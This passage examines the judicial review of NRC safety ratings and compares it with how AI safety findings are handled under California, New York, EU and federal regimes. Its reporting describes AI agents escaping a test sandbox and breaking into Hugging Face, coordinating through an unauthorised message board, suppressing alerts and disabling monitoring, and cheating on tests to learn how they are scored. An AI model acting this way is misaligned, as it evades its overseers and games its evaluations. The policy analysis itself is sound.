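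The Constitution is little help either. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had circulated a man's photograph among those of "active shoplifters" although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone, without the loss of some legal right, does not entitle a person to a hearing under the due process clause. A licensee seeking a hearing over a White finding on this ground would need to show that it had lost a legal right as well as reputation.

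### Orders and fines

Unlike a rating, an NRC order that modifies, suspends or revokes a licence entitles the licensee to a hearing, with review in a court of appeals afterwards. If the NRC ordered a plant with a Red finding to shut down until it had rebuilt its maintenance programme, the owner could dispute the facts on which the order relied, including a delta-CDF that it could not have contested in the internal appeal. Judges who had no part in the rating would normally hear the case. Nursing homes, too, usually cannot get a hearing before a judge until they have been sanctioned.

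A company is less likely to get into court by challenging a fine, because the NRC does not normally fine a company for a problem it has rated by colour. When it does impose a fine, the company may now be able to argue that it has a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves that right in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because defendants were entitled to a jury.

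Telephone companies tried to extend this to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had fined them for mishandling customers' location data. AT&T's fine was about $57 million. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the carriers by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026 (docket *No. 25-406*). The Court reasoned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), that an FCC penalty order does not by itself oblige anyone to pay. If the company refuses, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the case from the beginning, before a jury if either side wants one. Until the government wins, no interest accrues and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid penalty against the company in other proceedings.

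On the same day, the Court unanimously allowed the securities regulator to recover illegal profits without proving that investors had lost money. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) interprets the two decisions as refusing to extend *Jarkesy*. Farah (2026) reported in *Justices steer clear of energy enforcement in FCC fight* that the FCC ruling avoided a possible disruption to how energy agencies enforce their rules.

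The status of NRC fines is less certain. As with the FCC, the Attorney General has to sue to collect an unpaid fine. But unlike the communications statute, the Atomic Energy Act does not guarantee the company a completely new trial. If a court decided that the NRC's own findings would bind the company in that suit, the company would have a serious objection under *Jarkesy*. The agency could reply that *Jarkesy* relied partly on the close resemblance between securities fraud and fraud under the older, judge-made common law. A duty to test a feedwater pump has no obvious common-law equivalent.

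The FCC case is also relevant to ratings that carry no fine. The carriers said that no company wants to defy its main regulator, and that an unchallenged order would hurt their reputations. The Court did not think this made the orders binding. A licensee could still argue that a final colour has more effect inside the agency than a penalty order, because the NRC counts the colour in the Action Matrix immediately, whereas the FCC may not use an unpaid penalty against a company until a court has upheld it.

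Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) notes that the justices expressed no view on whether a company must pay before a court of appeals will review the penalty. But the ruling does give agencies a reason to keep their findings non-binding, because a non-binding finding requires no jury at that stage and, under *Bennett*, often can't be reviewed by a judge either.

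### A rating that is too low

Outsiders have even less chance of getting a court to review a colour rating. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the state and a landowning company challenged the NRC's licence for a private nuclear waste store. Pillsbury's *SCOTUS Rules Challenging Nuclear Regulatory Commission Licenses* explains that under the Hobbs Act only a party to the agency's proceeding can seek review. The company had asked to become a party and the NRC had turned it down. Texas had never asked, and commenting on the project did not make it a party.

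The challengers also argued that the NRC had acted entirely outside its powers, an argument courts occasionally consider even when a statute blocks the usual route to review. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the Court limited that argument to cases where an agency violates a specific prohibition in a statute. People also cannot use it if they have another meaningful way to get judicial review, such as appealing the refusal to let them become parties.

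A reactor's neighbours cannot become parties to a rating, because there is no formal proceeding for them to join. They can petition the NRC to act against the plant, and the Supreme Court held in 1985 that a challenge to a refusal goes to a court of appeals, but that court will usually decline to review the refusal. After the San Onofre group petitioned the NRC to halt the movement of spent fuel, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Federal Respondents' Response in Opposition to Petitioner's Motion for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2020) argued that the refusal was a matter for the agency's discretion. The judges dismissed the group's case. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Public Watchdogs v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a decision not to enforce is presumptively unreviewable unless the agency has adopted a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties.

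A licensee has at least an arguable case that a court can review a Red finding, while a neighbour who thinks a Green finding should have been Yellow has almost none. Going to court would therefore worsen the imbalance that the NRC's critics complain about.

### How closely a court would look

If a court did review a licensee's rating, it would usually ask whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on what this means is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had required carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically, and then cancelled the rule. It said that most manufacturers would choose automatic belts, which drivers could detach, so the safety benefit was doubtful. The Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone and had dismissed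 the benefits of automatic belts too quickly.

Under *State Farm*, an agency has to examine the relevant data and give a reasoned explanation that connects the facts to its decision. The Court listed several ways an agency can fail this standard, and the table applies them to the invented pump case.

| What the agency did wrong | Example in the pump dispute | Licensee's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an important part of the problem | The staff never mention the pipe that connects a second pump | Good |
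| Gave reasons that contradict the evidence | The staff keep 92 days of exposure and do not address a log showing that the pump ran 20 days after its last test | Good |
| Considered something the law does not allow | The staff raise the colour because the company has complained to Congress | Good, but hard to prove |
| Reached a result too implausible to be a difference of expert opinion | The staff assume that operators would always fail to connect the pipe, although they succeeded in every drill | Possible |
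| None of these | The staff explain why they chose a one-in-five chance of operator error, and the company prefers one in twenty | Poor |

In principle, a court could review modelling assumptions more closely than the NRC's appeal panels do. A judge applying *State Farm* could ask whether the staff's explanation made sense, but would not ask whether the company's number was better, so the closer review would matter only when the staff's reasoning was very weak.

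The court would also judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers could not make up for a poorly explained final letter with a better argument in their brief. A court could easily have ruled against the NRC over the first report that closed the Columbia finding, because it gave so little explanation. But the usual remedy is to send the decision back to the agency, and the staff could then write a fuller letter and choose the same colour again.

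### Predictions at the edge of what is known

Less than three weeks before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), which is much more favorable to agencies. The NRC had assumed, for use in licensing reactors, that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity into the environment. The agency could not test this because nobody had built a permanent repository. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption, saying that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science.

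The justices had reasons to defer beyond the difficulty of the subject. The NRC was using the assumption only to estimate environmental effects, not to decide whether a particular repository was safe. The assumption was also one figure in a table whose other figures were deliberately cautious. Finally, the NRC had discussed the uncertainty openly and explained why it thought the uncertainty would not change the outcome of individual licensing decisions. An agency that hid its doubts would have a much weaker claim to the same deference.

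Much of the Oconee dispute was about this sort of prediction. A court would almost certainly have accepted the NRC analysts' choice of which dam failures to count. It might have examined the last step more closely, where the staff settled on White partly by judgement, but their explanation of why the hole mattered would probably have been enough.

A more recent example is Callahan's decision on Diablo Canyon, where environmental groups argued that the NRC had acted arbitrarily in exempting the plant from the renewal deadline. The judges thought the agency had adequately explained why California's changing energy needs were a special circumstance, and that its file supported the finding of no undue risk to the public. They did not make their own assessment of the ageing reactors.

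### Questions of law

Courts defer to agencies much less on the meaning of statutes. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find the agency's view persuasive.

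The ruling did not change the deferential review of facts and policy. The Court repeated the distinction in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over the environmental study for a railway in Utah. It criticised lower courts for micromanaging such studies and told them to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to examine and in how much detail. That case concerned environmental law, but a regulator defending a safety rating would cite it.

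*Loper Bright* therefore matters little to most disputes over colours, which are about questions of fact, such as whether a pump was broken for 82 days or 92. A licensee could use the ruling if it argued that Congress had never allowed the NRC to impose some consequence of a rating, or that the NRC had misread the Atomic Energy Act when it found the underlying violation.

More often, the violation is of one of the NRC's own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court narrowed the deference courts give to agencies' interpretations of their own rules. A court must first try to interpret the rule itself. It defers only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous, and only to a reasonable interpretation that is the agency's official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its considered judgement. An interpretation that takes companies by surprise is unlikely to qualify. The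 backfit order at Byron and Braidwood would have been vulnerable on this point because it relied on a new interpretation.

The criteria for assigning colours are in a staff manual, not a regulation, so a company usually cannot enforce them as law. It can, however, cite an unexplained departure from the manual as evidence that the decision was arbitrary.

Courts treat changes of approach similarly. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavoured vaping liquids argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told them to expect one standard and then applied another. The Supreme Court accepted that an agency changing its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider whether companies had relied on the old position. It ruled for the FDA on this point because it did not find the agency's decisions inconsistent with its earlier guidance,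 which had been vague about what evidence companies should submit.

### When there is no model to check

These cases pull in opposite directions when an agency grades something that nobody can measure well, as would happen with most findings about AI.

The agency would first cite *Baltimore Gas* and argue that if judges defer most at the frontiers of science, they should defer to a regulator that has to grade a new kind of hazard before anyone has a good model of it. Waiting for a model could delay the grade until after an accident. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a decision to relax limits on media ownership, despite sparse data on how this would affect women and minority owners. The Court said that the law places no general duty on agencies to commission their own studies, and that a reasonable prediction from the available evidence was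 enough. The company also bears the burden of proof. If it has no validated model either, it will struggle to show that the grade contradicts the evidence.

The company would answer that courts defer to expertise an agency has used. In *Baltimore Gas*, the NRC had a long public record, had admitted what it did not know and had offset a hopeful assumption with cautious ones. A regulator that merely says a problem seems serious has done none of this. *State Farm* is the company's best authority, because the carmakers' regulator had also cited uncertainty, and the Court said that using the words "substantial uncertainty" does not justify a decision. Without a calculation, the written reasons alone must justify the grade. The company could also compare two of the regulator's own letters and ask why similar problems got different grades, which requires no risk model.

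A company has a stronger argument against a badly explained grade than against one that follows published criteria and addresses the company's evidence. A regulator without a model can therefore protect itself fairly easily by writing down its criteria, comparing each case with earlier ones and saying how unsure it is. If it does all that, a court is unlikely to overturn a grade merely because other experts would have chosen a lower one. Otherwise the company may win, although the regulator could then reissue the grade with better reasons.

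When a grade rests on inspectors' judgement instead of a model, the company also cannot point to a calculation error, which is the clearest kind. When the NRC publishes its frequencies and exposure times, a licensee can find a wrong date or a failure counted twice, and a judge can verify the mistake in the way Easterbrook described.

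## Who judges AI safety findings now, and how companies can answer

As of December 2026, no public body in the United States or the European Union is known to give AI safety findings an official severity rating like the NRC's colours. The one possible exception is a US federal review whose rules were still confidential in September. In California and the EU, the size of a penalty depends partly on how serious the breach was, and some AI companies sort their own models into risk tiers, but neither is an official rating of a fault that a regulator has found.

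An AI company therefore has no significance rating to contest. It can still dispute whether it had to report an incident, whether it broke its own safety policy, or whether the law covers a model.

| Regime | Who judges | Severity grade | How the company can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | The company first, then the Attorney General and a court | None, though severity affects the penalty | As a defendant in a lawsuit |
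| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The company first, then a new state office and the Attorney General | None so far | Rules still to come, then the courts |
| EU, AI Act | The European Commission | None, though gravity affects the fine | A reply before the decision, then the EU courts |
| Federal review before release (since June 2026) | Federal agencies | Not known | In private, or by not taking part |
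| White House accord (September 2026) | Auditors hired by the companies | None so far | In private, with the auditor |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

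The company makes the first judgement. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it and explain why it thinks the incident qualifies. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a company loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

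The office must review these reports, but the Act does not give it a rating scale or require it to send the company a conclusion, so the company has nothing to appeal. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review what they send. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information each year, starting in 2027.

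An NRC inspector would look for the shortfall that caused an incident. In California, only the Attorney General can formally do this, by suing a large developer for failing to report, making a misleading statement or breaking its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. A court would therefore give the first official view of how serious a breach was, at the end of a lawsuit.

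Companies write these frameworks themselves, so a company accused of breaking one can argue about what it meant. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its latest coding model. OpenAI rejected the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The watchdog could not sue under SB 53, and OpenAI could keep selling the model without a formal ruling.

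In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody was hurt and because the Act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

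The second reason is open to argument. The exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. A state lawyer could argue that the test was not meant to make the agents escape. The lawyer would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the episode pointed to a much larger possible disaster.

Another OpenAI disclosure may be a closer case. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has noted OpenAI's report in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If this happened in ordinary use, the exclusion for tests would not apply. OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether the episode met the rest of the definition, and outsiders could not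 request any report it made.

California is also preparing for private auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws signed on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that the verification organisations would review models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. Companies can decline a recommendation more easily than a rating, unless another law attaches consequences to ignoring it.

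The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international auditing standards were still developing. A company that failed a Californian audit could raise a similar objection in its own dispute by pointing to a national standard it had met.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and much of it now follows California's law. One large difference, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules.

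Companies will report critical safety incidents to that department, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and the new office will enforce some of the duties on large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which covers the version signed in December 2025, lists a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which the state Attorney General would seek in court.

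Of the two states, New York is more likely to develop a procedure like the NRC's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers broad. The department also supervises state-chartered banks, so its staff already know how to grade an institution and hear its objections. It might write rules on how the office notifies a company of a finding and how long the company has to reply. Without such rules, a company would probably have to wait for a final decision and then challenge it in state court.

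### The European Union

The European Union has the most developed procedure. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. National authorities supervise most other AI products.

A case can start with a complaint from a business that builds on a model, or with an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission or outside experts it appoints can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

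The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before it demands information or measures, and the matter can end there if the company offers suitable commitments and the Commission makes them binding. The Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, whereas a reactor owner gets 40 days to answer a preliminary colour rating. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply.

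Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, far more than California's $1 million. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets the amount, but the Act does not divide gravity into levels.

The nearest thing to a severity scale is in the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply. It gives signatories a deadline for a first report based on the kind of harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company could dispute which deadline applied to an incident, but the category doesn't measure how badly the company performed.

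A company can also contest whether its model belongs in the stricter class of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and if the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The NRC offers no similar reassessment of a final colour, though a colour rates a particular shortfall, while the EU classification covers the model and its capabilities.

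After a decision, the company has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. The decision normally stays in force in the meantime, although the court can suspend it. The Act gives EU judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can replace the Commission's figure with their own. Their figure can be higher, and a reactor owner takes the same risk with an NRC appeal panel.

According to KQED, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had not yet been released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer in that position could begin a dispute by arguing that the Commission had no power over the model, before anyone discussed how serious its escape was.

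### Voluntary review in Washington

The federal government has no equivalent procedure. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets agencies check the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can choose whether to take part, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it changed after industry objections, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI.

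In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind federal AI reviews. While it stays confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers grade their findings. Bank ratings are also confidential, but Congress requires bank regulators to offer an appeal, and the appeal procedures are public. An AI company unhappy with a federal review can argue with the reviewers or stop taking part, but if it stops, it could lose the goodwill of a government that is also a large customer.

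The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, adds private auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

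The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards exist. An auditor who criticises a company's controls in January will rely on professional judgement or a borrowed standard, and the company can fairly object that nobody had told it what was required. This objection should weaken once the standards exist, provided they are specific enough for an auditor to say that a company has failed to meet one.

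Auditors usually show a client their draft and record its response, so a company would have a chance to answer. But if the standards do not cover disagreements, the company will have the stronger position because it hired the auditor and might replace it. An NRC inspector, by contrast, does not depend on the licensee for work. Since the accord is voluntary, the main penalty for ignoring an auditor may be embarrassment, or a lawsuit accusing the company of misleading the public about its promises.

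### Proposals for stronger powers

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

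The inside evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. They could see the facts of a case as it developed, so there would probably be fewer disputes about what happened and more about what it meant. The waiting period would also lead to disputes over its threshold, because somebody would have to decide whether a model was "much stronger" than the last.

If the government could block training runs, delay would hurt the company disputing a decision rather than help it. A reactor with a White finding keeps running while its owner disputes the colour, but a company whose training run had been stopped would lose time to its competitors every day, so it would want a very fast appeal. The NRC's timetable would be far too slow, since it allows 90 days just to get from a preliminary rating to a final one. However, a block would be much easier to challenge in court than a rating, because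 it would forbid the company to do something.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, since large laboratories can afford testing that would strain a smaller rival, and their former staff would be obvious candidates for evaluators' jobs. But the power to block training would first affect the companies training the strongest models, including Amodei's own. Sacks's objection is a reason to keep the people who hear appeals separate from the companies that helped write the tests. It is a weaker reason to have no official findings, because the companies would then be the only judges of their own safety.

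California may legislate first. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations, announced on 18 November, for state-set standards, independent testing at every stage of a model's life, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

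Standards set by the state would at least stop companies arguing about the meaning of their own frameworks. Emergency shutdowns would be harder to design fairly, because the state could hardly give a company ten days' notice in an emergency. The company's hearing would have to come afterwards, and legislators would have to decide how soon and whether the state would compensate the company for a mistaken order.

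### Findings by private investigators

The most detailed judgements of AI incidents so far have come from outside any regulator. In August, METR, an independent group that tests AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

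METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, and that stealing the answers was a lesser motive. Hugging Face's investigation pointed to an attempt to get the answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference could affect how a regulator describes the shortfall. An attempt to get the answers suggests that OpenAI should have guarded its test material better, whereas an interest in the scoring suggests a problem with what training had taught the agents to pursue. Nobody is responsible for settling the question, and both accounts remain on the organisations' websites.

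OpenAI did not have to dispute METR's findings. When California sued, a company spokesperson listed the publication of independent reports among the steps OpenAI had taken since the attack. An outside investigation can help a company's defence in this way, but investigators without legal powers depend on the company for records, and a developer that expected a damaging report could refuse access.

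Gray Swan, a security startup, opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December. It shows how often AI agents cheat across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

These figures rank companies' products in public, like ratings, but a cheating rate shows only how often a model cheats, not how much harm the cheating could do. A model that rarely cheats might do so in the most dangerous cases. The rate also measures the model's behaviour, so it does not show which part of the developer's work was at fault. A company that dislikes its score can criticise the test or release a better model, but Gray Swan has no official duty to answer the criticism.

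### California's suit against OpenAI

A court may have to make the first official judgement on whether an AI company's safeguards were adequate. California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

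Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

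That reply does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misled people, because other laboratories' difficulties have little bearing on whether OpenAI's promises were true. The judge can compare what the company promised about monitoring and secure testing with what its records show. The reply is more useful against the nuisance claim, which requires a judgement about whether OpenAI's conduct unreasonably endangered the public. Common practice matters more to that judgement, although Bonta could answer that a whole industry can be careless.

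OpenAI cannot answer only that it complied with SB 53, because the Act's duties add to those in other laws and do not limit other remedies. It could still point out that legislators had recently considered which incidents were serious enough to report and set a high threshold.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has let the state see. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company at the end of September. The office says OpenAI supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some of the incidents only in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The NRC rarely has to argue about access like this because its resident inspectors already work at the plant.

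Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. That leaves at least 53 not publicly disclosed. OpenAI might call these trivial, as an NRC licensee might call a shortfall minor. The NRC has a written test for "minor", with worked examples, but there is no official equivalent for AI incidents. The judge would have to assess the 53 individually or decide that the company should have disclosed them all.

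The possible penalties show how awkwardly the Unfair Competition Law fits this case. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would bring $400,000 in penalties, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the judge instead counted each misled customer, the total could be enormous, but it would reflect the size of OpenAI's business more than the danger of its tests. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. A detailed court order on testing could matter more than the money.

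OpenAI will be able to call its own experts, question the state's experts and appeal, which is a fuller hearing than any reactor owner gets when disputing a colour rating. A judge would probably decide the case without a jury, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that there is no right to a jury in government suits under the Unfair Competition Law. The parties could also settle, which might change OpenAI's testing without a ruling on whether the old safeguards were good enough.

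## How a dispute over an AI rating would run without a validated risk model

There are no official AI grades to contest so far, so the best evidence on how a dispute would run comes from the NRC. It graded whole nuclear plants by judgement before 2000 and still uses judgement when its risk models do not fit a problem.

### Three predictions

One prediction is that AI companies would overturn ratings easily. A regulator with no accepted calculation would struggle to explain why a problem was "serious" rather than "moderate", and a company could always find an expert who called it moderate. Lochbaum (2014) similarly argued in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* that the NRC's old grades covered such broad areas that anyone could pick examples to support a view they already held. When the NRC cited something from nearly two years earlier, the owner could reply that the plant had since improved.

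The opposite prediction is that the ratings would be almost impossible to overturn, because a company can't prove an opinion wrong. Uhle made a similar complaint in 2019, that none of the grounds for appeal lets a reactor owner argue that the staff weighed the evidence badly. Under the NRC's guidance, its staff do not need "proof" of the assumptions behind a rating, and they alone are responsible for the result.

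The remaining view is that regulators should not grade severity at all. Duties would follow from facts, so a company whose monitoring was off for more than a set time would have to report it and accept an inspection, however dangerous anyone thought the lapse was. The nuclear industry proposed something similar in the late 1990s. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024), it wanted to measure plants by objective indicators, each with a threshold that would trigger a response from the regulator. Reporting deadlines for AI incidents in California and the EU already work partly this way.

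Lochbaum, Uhle and the industry were all writing about reactors, so these are parallels and not positions in a debate about AI.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a company uses AI agents to write and test software on its own network. A separate program monitors the agents and alerts staff to anything suspicious. An engineer makes a configuration error that switches the monitoring off, and nobody notices for 12 days. During that time the agents can change shared code, but another control blocks their access to the company's model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Activity logs survive for 10 of the 12 days, and staff who read them afterwards find nothing harmful.

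A hypothetical regulator uses four grades: minor, moderate, serious and critical. It follows the NRC's procedure, rates the lapse "serious" and orders an outside inspection of the company's controls. The company accepts that its own error left the monitoring off and that it broke its published safety policy. It argues only that the grade should be "moderate", which would not lead to an inspection.

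### Why a calculation would not settle the grade

The regulator could try to imitate delta-CDF by estimating how much the lapse raised the yearly chance of a serious accident. It would multiply three figures: how many harmful actions the agents attempt in a year, what share of them the monitoring would have stopped, and what share of those would otherwise have ended in a serious accident. It would then scale the result to 12 days out of 365. The exposure time, which reactor owners often dispute, is the only one of these four figures anybody knows.

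Suppose the estimate is 20 in a million, but it could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The table shows that range on the NRC's scale.

| If the true figure is | Increase in yearly chance | NRC colour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower | 0.2 in a million | Green |
| 10 times lower | 2 in a million | White |
| As estimated | 20 in a million | Yellow |
| 10 times higher | 200 in a million | Red |
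| 100 times higher | 2,000 in a million | Red |

The range covers all four colours. The range around any best estimate in the White or Yellow band would also do so, because those two bands together span a factor of 100 and the uncertainty spans a factor of 10,000.

The factor of 100 is an assumption, but modest errors are enough to produce it. If each of the three unknown figures were wrong by a factor of five in the same direction, their product would be wrong by a factor of 125. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the product would typically be uncertain by a factor of about 16, which is still enough to span White to Red.

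The NRC's scale might not make sense for AI because it is based on core damage, an event that engineers have defined and studied for decades. An AI regulator would first have to choose what counts as a serious accident, and the company could dispute that choice too.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* separates three sources of doubt in a risk estimate. The inputs may be wrong, the model may not match the real plant, or the model may leave something out. Analysts can put a range on the inputs and run the model with different assumptions, but they cannot calculate the effect of something that isn't in the model. In the invented case, much of the doubt comes from omissions. Nobody knows what the agents did on the two days without logs, and the agents might be capable of a kind of harm that nobody thought to include.

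### What happened to the NRC's old grades

The NRC has already tried grading safety without a calculation. Lochbaum (2016), in *Reactor Oversight Process*, recounts that in the 1970s the agency graded reactors A, B or C twice a year. C, the lowest grade, meant acceptable. Three Mile Island received Bs shortly before its 1979 accident.

The NRC then replaced the letters with scores of 1, 2 or 3, set every 12 to 24 months for broad areas such as maintenance and engineering. From the late 1980s, senior managers also met to decide which plants belonged on a "Watch List". The NRC's regional heads could override the group, and the NRC concedes that some of the resulting decisions may not have fitted the data. A plant on the list usually faced a meeting with the commissioners and a shutdown of one to two years, which could cost perhaps $250 million to $500 million in the dollars of the time. The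 Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly eight of the scoring system's last ten years.

By the mid-1990s the industry, the public and Congress were all complaining that the process was subjective and unpredictable, and that different regions attached different significance to similar problems. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, a vote for this year's inspection cuts, still cites the old system's reputation as "inconsistent, overly subjective". Lochbaum objected that the scores failed to catch decline early. More than three dozen reactors had to stay shut for over a year while the system was in use, compared with two in the first 16 years of its successor.

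This history gives limited support to the prediction that companies would easily overturn judgement-based ratings. The grades had no firm basis and owners could dismiss a poor score, but a place on the Watch List could still keep a plant shut for a year or more. The system ended because critics attacked it as a whole, not because owners won individual disputes. An AI regulator with vague grades might similarly win every dispute until legislators lost patience.

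The NRC also found that attaching numbers to judgements did not satisfy its critics. In 1998 the staff proposed scoring each inspection finding by its safety significance and adding up the points. The commissioners objected to the scoring and the colour codes, so the staff started again with help from the industry and the public. That work led to the present system, which uses a risk model to set many of its colours.

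A risk model did not make the ratings reliable either, because it could only grade problems that inspectors had found. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had only Green ratings in the first quarter of 2002, when it shut down for more than two years. Lochbaum recounts that the NRC later calculated that the plant's problems had brought it closer to a meltdown than any American reactor since Three Mile Island.

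### How the NRC rates by judgement today

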